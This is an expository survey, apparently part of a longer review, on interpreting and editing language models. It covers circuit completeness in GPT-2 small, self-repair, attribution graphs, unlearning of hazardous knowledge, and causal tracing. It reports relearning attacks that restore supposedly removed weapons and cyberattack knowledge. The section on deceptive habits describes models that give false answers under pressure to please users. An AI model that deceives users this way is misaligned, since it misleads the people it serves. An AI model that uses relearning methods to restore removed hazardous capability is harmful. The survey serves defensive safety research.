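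Circuits can do very well on the test that is easier to run. Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The athlete that the managers *like*". About 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. The attention heads kept working throughout, so this result covers only the MLP neurons.

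In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95 percent of that probability, but ablating those neurons still left 20 percent of it. Some of this remainder may come from neurons that the circuit omits. Some may also come from the attention heads and the representations of the words themselves, because Korznikov and colleagues did not subtract what would remain with every neuron ablated.

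### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed the subset test for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the task, the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. For example, if a sentence opens with Mary and John going shopping and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, and this difference serves as $F$.

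The researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. They traced the circuit backwards from the model's output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a head sends to chosen later components. This separates the head's direct effect on those components from effects that pass through other heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

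| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous Token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Mover heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
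| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when someone ablates the Name Mover heads |

The researchers found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed anything. They ablated all three Name Mover heads at once, which should have left the model with no way to output the name, but the score difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads had started copying it. Four of the eight backups resembled Name Mover heads even before the ablation. The others were more varied, and one mainly copied the wrong name. The Negative Name Mover heads also opposed the right answer less after the ablation, and one began to support it.

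Whether a complete account should include the backup heads depends on what the account is for. They contribute little in the intact model, so an account of how it normally produces "Mary" could omit most of them, but someone who wants to stop the model from producing "Mary" would need to include them. The number of backup heads also depends partly on the chosen cut-off, which Wang and colleagues set at an effect of 2 percent.

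The full circuit of 26 heads reached 87 percent of the model's score difference. To test completeness, the researchers chose the subset $K$ in three ways. The circuit and the model stayed close when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole class. The third method built $K$ one step at a time, always choosing the addition that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. This produced gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the intact model's entire score difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. A circuit can therefore look complete when heads are removed at random or by class, even though a deliberate search would show that it leaves something out.

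Faithfulness was a poor guide to completeness in this case. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was at least as faithful as the full one, differing from the model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But the simpler circuit failed the easier completeness tests, in which the researchers ablated random subsets and whole classes.

The analysis by Wang and colleagues was also narrow in scope. They left the MLPs intact, although ablating all of them after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, and their sentences came from 15 templates. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. They had expected more errors because the circuit relies on detecting repetition, but the S-Inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which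 the original analysis did not cover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on general text. The repair was usually partial, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. One cause was the rescaling step just before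 the output, which can amplify the remaining signals when a head's contribution disappears.

Self-repair can make an important component look redundant when a researcher ablates it. The repaired model also works differently from the intact one, so a researcher who studies the repaired model may describe a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

### AND, OR and additive gates

Backups are one example of what automatic circuit searches can miss. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a component's incoming connections by whether they combine as AND, OR or "ADDER" gates, which correspond to the three cases of the toy model. A search by noising misses redundant inputs to OR gates, and a search by denoising misses cooperating inputs to AND gates. Both find ADDER gates.

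How much a search misses depends on its method.

| Method | Missed with noising | Missed with denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, which tests connections in turn and discards those with little effect | Part of each OR gate | Part of each AND gate |
| Linear estimation, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once | Whole OR gates | Whole AND gates |
| Learned masks, which optimize the choice of connections to keep | Part of each OR gate | Part of each AND gate |

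Suppose a greedy search with noising reaches an OR gate with inputs A and B. Corrupting A changes nothing, because B is still working, so the search discards A. Corrupting B now eliminates the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Linear estimation estimates the effect of each input while the other is intact, so both look useless and are discarded.

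Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to omit redundant parts. For removal, this means that a developer who ablates only the connections such a search finds may leave a working alternative behind.

Chen and colleagues propose searching by both noising and denoising. A connection found only by noising probably belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an additive gate. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and two others, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the combined circuits varied less between runs. In the indirect-object task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

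The evidence has some weaknesses. The classification puts some additive connections in the wrong group unless the two searches return circuits of about the same size. Chen and colleagues also measured completeness with the test that needs less computation, which a circuit can pass with only one input to each AND gate. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

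### Different circuits for the same behaviour

In the OR case, {A} and {B} are equally small and equally faithful, so a researcher looking for the smallest faithful circuit has no reason to prefer one to the other. This is called non-identifiability: the evidence cannot single out one explanation, however much of it there is. The stricter subset test would help here, because only {A, B} passes it. But according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different ones met the field's usual criteria.

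Circuits extracted from language models are also subject to ordinary statistical noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for three simple tasks, repeating each extraction on 100 random resamples of the prompts. The average overlap between circuits (the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit) was 0.56. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

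Changing how a circuit is extracted could matter more. In one task, the model must complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. Two sets of options for the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, although each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. The overlap was sometimes just as low in the indirect-object task. But these low-overlap circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so they were failed attempts to find a good circuit rather than rival explanations.

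Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect exactly on individual prompts and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They note that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resamples is at least 0.8.

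Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must predict "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger. The circuits looked specialized, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups was enough to achieve at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

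The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Using the same analysis, they found circuits that differed in structure and function. This result makes it more credible that common and rare words share a mechanism, although they did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

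Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a small choice in evaluation can make a circuit look much better than it is. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the ones it selected.

The choice of what to compare has a similar influence. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. The two models' circuits shared many attention heads when the researchers used a fixed rule to choose among heads with equal scores, but far fewer when they chose among those heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close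 to chance.

Some conclusions were less fragile. Sheng and Fu identified components that a model used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs and largely preserved it on the single-rule ones. An intervention can therefore have a predictable effect even when there is no unique circuit, which helps someone who wants to edit a model. Removing a behaviour is harder, because it requires disabling every circuit that can produce it.

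### Coverage in attribution graphs

Coverage is the degree to which an account is complete. Anthropic's attribution graphs, for example, map the steps a model takes to reach its next token on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes these graphs by replacing the model's MLPs with a trained substitute built from millions of features similar to those of an SAE. With 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the substitute had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLPs with features left the most likely next token unchanged on 50 percent of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

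Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" to each prompt's graph to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret an error node or trace what produced it. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. If each step in a chain of three gets 10 percent of its input from errors, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. For one prompt, they report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

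The graphs are still too large to read, so the researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20 percent.

On unusual prompts, error nodes can hide the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask for malicious software. The researchers could not trace what led to the refusal, because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a serious gap for a safety tool, since attackers often write unusual prompts.

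A high score would not guarantee a full explanation either. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that it found the name by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may answer because something has suppressed a feature for declining to answer.

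The features may also reach the same result as the model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by ablating features in the real model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, but predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a wide range of prompts. They informally estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also studied how the model writes rhyming poems, and found features for planned rhyme words in about half of them. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have lacked the relevant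 features, and incomplete coverage makes it hard to tell which.

### Guarantees for every input

All of these measurements come from samples of prompts, but a guarantee has to cover every input in its domain. A researcher can run the model on every input only if the domain is very small. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{70}$ possible prompts of just 15 tokens.

An account of a model's mechanism can shorten a proof of the model's performance by covering many inputs at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained to find the largest number in a short list. If a proof can show that the attention head always attends most to the largest number, by a wide enough margin, it doesn't have to check each list separately. The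 proof has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained, so omissions show up as a weaker guarantee.

The researchers developed 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter lower bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was the many small errors with no apparent structure. These errors may largely cancel out when the model runs, but unless this can be proved, the proof must use the sum of their worst cases, which can make the bound too weak to be useful.

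## Removing a capability

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. Ideally, the model would end up like one that had never learned the material, with everything else intact. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of success. With behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material in response to ordinary prompts. With representation-level attenuation, the traces of the material inside the model are weaker too. With true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never saw the material in training. None of the families of methods in their survey, which covers research up to mid-2026, achieves true forgetting, though they consider it the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, such as practical information about biological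 agents.

### The argument from necessity

The idea that removal requires necessity rests on a simple argument:

1. On the tested prompts, the capability disappears when a researcher ablates a component.
2. The developer permanently deletes that component.
3. Therefore, the model no longer has the capability.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the model may still have the capability on prompts that nobody tested. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites a method meant to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. Other researchers recovered some of the information by changing the format of the questions.

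Redundancy makes such failures more likely. In the toy model's OR case, if B is off on every tested prompt, deleting A will appear to remove the capability, but the capability will survive on prompts where B is on. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small cause the same problem if they take over on only some prompts.

Training can also restore a route that is inactive on every prompt. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is max(A, *w*B), where *w* is a weight that is currently 0. Ablating A eliminates the behaviour on every prompt. But B still computes what the behaviour needs, and a little training can raise *w* to 1 and restore the behaviour in full. Even proving that a component is necessary on every prompt therefore doesn't show that ablating it removes the capability.

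The argument fails because its conclusion has a different quantifier from its premises. Ablation shows that *one* route mattered on the tested prompts. Removal requires *every* remaining route to fail, including routes that training could open. It also needs a limit, because enough training could teach the capability to a model that never had it. Let $\theta'$ be the weights after the deletion, $X$ the prompts that someone could try, and $R$ the training runs that they could afford, including no training at all. The developer has removed the capability within this budget if

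$$\max_{r \in R}\ \max_{x \in X}\ m\big(r(\theta'), x\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r(\theta')$ is the model after training run $r$, $m$ is the strength of the capability, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest level that the developer considers harmless. An ablation experiment checks this for a small sample of $X$ and for no training.

The right budget depends on how the developer releases the model. If a company keeps the weights private and only sells access to replies, outsiders can vary the prompts but cannot train the model. If it publishes the weights, the budget has to include training. Letting customers fine-tune the model falls in between, because the company can inspect their data and limit their training.

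A capability can be removed even if no single component is necessary for it. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the capability, deleting both removes it. Evidence of necessity can suggest where to intervene, but deciding whether to release the model requires evidence about how much of the capability remains after the intervention.

### Choosing which weights to change

Knowing where a capability is located might still make its removal more robust. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on facts such as which sport an athlete plays, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that models recall such facts in two stages. In the lookup stage, certain MLP layers add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later components move this information to the end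 of the prompt and turn it into an answer. If a developer disrupts only the extraction stage, the information stays in the vector, and the model might still retrieve it by another route.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage by training probes on every layer and choosing the MLP layers where the sport quickly became easier to read. For CounterFact, a second and more varied set of facts, they used path patching to find first the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

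They compared these lookup layers with several alternatives:

- the components that affect the output most, according to causal tracing (a form of activation patching) or a faster approximation called attribution patching;
- randomly chosen components, or randomly chosen MLPs;
- all the MLPs;
- the whole model.

The lookup, output-based and random selections contained the same number of weights. The researchers then trained only the chosen weights to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the 1,567 athletes, while preserving other facts and general language ability.

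When the researchers asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree. Models with those edits chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Which weights were edited mattered much less when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf.

The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after lookup edits. Probes also found the least information after the lookup edits. After the output-based edits, they could still read the true sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

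In another experiment, Guo and colleagues set selected weights to zero instead of retraining them, which is closer to the deletion in the argument from necessity. When the same number of weights was deleted, targeting the lookup layers was again the most robust choice. When the procedure was not directed to those layers, it mostly deleted weights from the extraction stage.

These results count against using necessity tests, which measure how much the output depends on a component, to choose which components to edit. The better choice was based on an account of the order in which the model computes the answer, and for the sports facts the researchers identified the components with probes, which show only association. But the relearning evidence comes from the sports task alone. With CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing regardless of which components had been edited. In the sports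 task, when all the athletes tested play the same sport, a model that relearns the answer for half of them can give the same answer for the rest. A capability such as planning an experiment also requires far more than recalling facts with three possible answers.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Relearning tests have a basic ambiguity: the extra training may uncover hidden knowledge, or it may simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to separate the two. They began with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

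$$I\big(U(\theta); Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it using independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model infer the year of another, any improvement on the remaining fifth must come from information that was still in the weights.

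Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts covered historical dates, exam subjects and hazardous knowledge. They tried three unlearning methods. The first trained the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and well on others, and the second trained it on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disrupts the activations that unwanted text produces and preserves the rest. In models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on other material, they recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy, whichever unlearning method had been used.

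The 88 percent figure overstates how much of the information survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent, which is 42 percent of the original accuracy. But 88 percent is far above that level, so most of the supposedly removed knowledge was only hidden.

High accuracy on the untouched facts proves that information remained. Accuracy near chance would have been harder to interpret, because it would have shown only that this particular retraining did not recover any. Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning method as the one that does best against the strongest possible attack, but an experiment can try only some attacks.

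They also warn against testing a removal method by teaching a model new facts and then removing them. Such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from the model's original training, so these tests can make the method look more robust than it is.

### Relearning hazardous knowledge

By 2026, researchers had applied relearning tests to many more methods. WMDP, a common benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used it to compare 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

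Their framework, TRIAGE, measures where unlearning has changed the model. For each weight $\theta_i$ and collection of texts $C$, they calculated

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. A large value means that a small change in the weight would have a large effect on the error. They compared these values before and after unlearning for three collections: the hazardous material, related material that the model should keep, and general text. They then put 11 of the unlearned models through a relearning test.

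| Where unlearning changed the model | Models | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nowhere | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mainly on hazardous and related material | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| On general text as well | 3 | 0 to 1.2 |

Unlearning damaged the models in the bottom row so badly that they could no longer answer general questions properly. They look the most resistant only because they had little left to recover. A low recovery figure is therefore meaningless unless someone has checked that the model still works.

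After this training, models treated with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, and those treated with its variant Adaptive-RMU regained 30. These gains are roughly as large as the original losses. Methods that reduced accuracy to chance, which is 25 percent on four-option questions, had cut it by 55 to 59 percent, which implies an original accuracy of about 60 percent. RMU's 48 percent cut was therefore a little under 30 points. The same training barely changed the scores of the models in the top row, which still had their hazardous knowledge, so the training probably restored knowledge rather than adding more.

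Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with larger internal changes on the hazardous material tended to regain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This is partly expected, since a model can only regain what it has lost. But it means that a large internal change is not evidence of lasting removal. The knowledge may be gone, suppressed, or carried by another route. Unlearning was also not very specific, since RMU reduced accuracy on related subjects, such as virology and college biology, by 28 percent.

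The failure extends beyond a few methods. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences, and ordinary fine-tuning eventually brought every defended model to the target accuracy of 60 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Ataee and Triantafillou also cite work by Bakman and colleagues (2026) in which a single training step recovered forgotten knowledge.

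### Why knowledge returns, and methods that resist

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute the fragility of unlearning to the directions in activation space that it changes. They analysed Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the material to be forgotten and ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Standard unlearning mainly changes activations along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes, but much less of the changes along minor directions.

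In a simplified mathematical model of training, they derived the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant. If relearning has reversed 99 percent of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 4.5 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. According to the formula, 100 times as much training would close the gap. But Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signals along minor directions tend to cancel out across examples, which would make recovery unreliable even with unlimited training.

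They therefore designed a method that excludes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so that the changes occur in the minor ones. It worked best when combined with two existing techniques. The table compares this combination with plain RMU, using Deeb and Roger's split between facts for retraining and facts for testing. "Years" is a set of historical dates.

| Questions | Original accuracy | RMU: before → after relearning | Combined method: before → after relearning |
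|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The combined method also did less damage to the model's general knowledge than RMU did. On a broad test of that knowledge, the original model scored 65.1 percent. It scored about 64 percent after the combined method and between 45 and 57 percent after RMU.

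These are the best results so far on a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from teaching it again. On the biology questions, the relearned model scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so retraining recovered little information from the weights. To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues excluded the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions then rose to about 37 percent after relearning, compared with 31.6 percent for their own method. Before relearning, the two control models scored about 20 percent, which is worse than guessing. This could be chance variation, or the models could still have encoded the right answers and avoided them.

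Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning and caution against treating their method as a complete guarantee. For example, they did not test it against jailbreaks. For the removal condition, they showed that a known set of training runs fails to restore the capability, which is weaker than showing that every affordable run fails.

Another approach makes harmful training less effective without necessarily removing anything. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) present BECON, which adjusts the weights so that small training steps on harmful examples bring little improvement. They added it to NPO, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and tested both versions on WMDP's biology questions. After three passes through the relearning data, accuracy had risen from 26 to 51 percent with NPO alone but was still 26 percent with BECON.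 When they increased the relearning examples to 60, accuracy reached 63 percent with NPO alone and 36 percent with BECON.

A model can resist training and still contain all the information, so this result is weaker evidence of forgetting than the figures might suggest. It shows how much training a defence can withstand. In a separate experiment on harmful replies, BECON held up well against light fine-tuning but lost its advantage under the longest training, after which 52.5 percent of its replies were harmful, compared with about 55 percent for two earlier defences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. If a developer publishes the weights, this may deter casual misuse, but an attacker can keep training them.

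### Removing a deceptive habit

Some unwanted behaviours do not depend on unwanted knowledge. A model may have learned the right answer to a question but still agree with a user's mistake when instructed to please them. Deleting the fact would be counterproductive, because an honest answer requires it. The developer wants to remove the connection between the instruction and the false answer.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried this on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They asked each question with and without pressure and kept the cases in which the model answered truthfully without pressure but deceptively under it. They then trained the model, under pressure, to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning and give its honest answer anyway. The acknowledgement matters because models trained only on their pressure-free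 answers learned to ignore the context altogether, and also stopped following harmless instructions and keeping secrets they had been asked to keep.

On new questions, deception fell from 50 percent or more to between 1 and 2.5 percent, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of it. The same fine-tuning was much less effective at producing deception on questions where the original model had been honest. This suggests that some of what produced the original deception remained in the weights, since otherwise the fine-tuning should have been about equally effective on both kinds of question. Tang and Khanna made the removal withstand the ten-step attack by simulating it during training, but the model then made less use of legitimate context.

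### What a probe finds after an edit

Researchers can infer what is left in a model from what it can regain in relearning tests, or they can use a probe to look for traces directly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small transformer with 32 attention heads to recite a secret sentence. Causal tracing attributed the recitation to a single head. Editing only that head changed 0.76 percent of the weights and reduced the probability of the secret from 1 to 0.00013.

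This is close to an ideal case for the argument from necessity, because the behaviour depended on one identifiable part and almost vanished when the researchers changed it. Yet a probe still distinguished the secret from other text with perfect accuracy. The result was the same for five published unlearning methods. Rupa and Andy also got the same result with MEMIT, which edits stored associations directly, on a model with nine secrets. Training a fresh copy to imitate a model that had never seen the secrets came closer to removing the trace, but the probe still reached 92 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent on the model it imitated.

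The probe shows that the edits left a trace, but not that anyone could recover the sentence from it. Rupa and Andy trained their main probe on some memorized passages and tested it on others, so that it would recognize memorized text in general. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they removed the direction that this probe reads at one layer. The model still recited its memorized passages, and the average probability per token fell by at most about 11 percent. The trace and the recitation are therefore at least partly separate. Some of the signal does not come from memory, because a version of the model with random weights produced a signal more than half as strong.

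A probe can also make an edit look more successful than it was. After one intervention, a newly trained probe got every held-out passage wrong. Reversing its answers would make them all right, so an accuracy of zero doesn't show that the information was removed. Only accuracy near chance suggests that the information is missing, and only for the kind of classifier the auditor tried.

### Erasing a concept

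Concept erasure aims to remove everything in a model that represents a particular concept. One approach edits activations, as ablating the refusal direction does. One such method, LEACE, can guarantee that no linear classifier can read a known concept from the activations it has altered. But later layers can still compute the concept again. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the signal at that layer fell by three quarters, but it partly returned two layers later.

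Training the model to represent memorized and ordinary text similarly along the probe's direction at several layers made the memorized passages about 26 times less likely per token, with a modest loss of general language ability. The best of eight kinds of classifier could still tell the two types of text apart 90 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent before. A broader version of the training reduced a linear probe to chance at some layers, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 79 percent there.

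Another approach changes the weights, so the erasure needs no extra software at run time. Barez and colleagues discuss one such method, PISCES, among the safety applications of interpretability. PISCES uses a dictionary of features to break down the vectors that MLP neurons write into the residual stream. It then identifies the features for the unwanted concept and subtracts them from the weights. In principle, this is more precise than retraining whole layers, because a neuron can keep its contributions to other concepts.

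To erase a concept through dictionary features, a developer has to find every feature that carries it, and whatever the dictionary fails to capture stays in the weights. This therefore requires evidence closer to completeness than to necessity. Hong and colleagues (2024), whom Guo and colleagues also cite, tried to unlearn concepts by targeting the MLPs that held traces of them, but found no practical method that removed the traces.

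### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid searching for the heads or neurons that would store dangerous material by removing that material from the data before training the model. This works under Deeb and Roger's definition because if nothing in the training data depends on the answer to a question, the weights cannot depend on it either, and the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. This is also the only approach that aims directly at true forgetting, since it produces a model trained without the material.

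In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered filtering impractical because the datasets are large and the initial training would have to be repeated. That objection is strongest for a model that already exists. A developer about to train a new model has to pay for the training anyway, so the only additional cost is the filter.

Filtering also has a completeness problem, but it concerns documents instead of components. A filter may miss a dangerous passage, or the model may work out the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that remains. A stricter filter reduces these risks but removes more legitimate biology. Filtering also cannot stop users from supplying the material themselves, in a prompt or through further training.

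Rosati and colleagues tested ten defences, including a strictly filtered model from the Deep Ignorance project. Before relearning, this model answered 41 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, the highest score of the ten, so a tester who looked only at behaviour would have ranked it last. But it was the slowest to reach 60 percent. In the one setting where all ten reached that score, it took nearly twice as many training steps as the next slowest. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model had a different base model from the others, and its unfiltered counterpart also responded less readily to gentle training.

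A fairer test would use two models that differ only in whether their developers filtered the training data, and apply unlearning to the unfiltered one. The filtered model would show how much training it takes to teach the capability from scratch, a baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from ordinary relearning tests. If the unlearned model needed much less training, it must have kept part of what its developers meant to remove.

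## Editing facts and steering behaviour

Sometimes a developer wants to change what a model says rather than remove a capability, for example to correct a wrong fact or make its answers more truthful. Under the hypothesis, this use requires only evidence of sufficiency. The developer needs a place where a change is enough to produce the new behaviour, even if the model computed the old behaviour elsewhere. The best-known editing methods started from a different idea, which was to find where the model stores a fact and rewrite it there.

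### Locating a fact with causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". To find where this knowledge comes in, the researchers run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they save all the activations.
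2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representations of the words "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position.

The effect of an activation $h$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

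This is a denoising test, and therefore a test of sufficiency.

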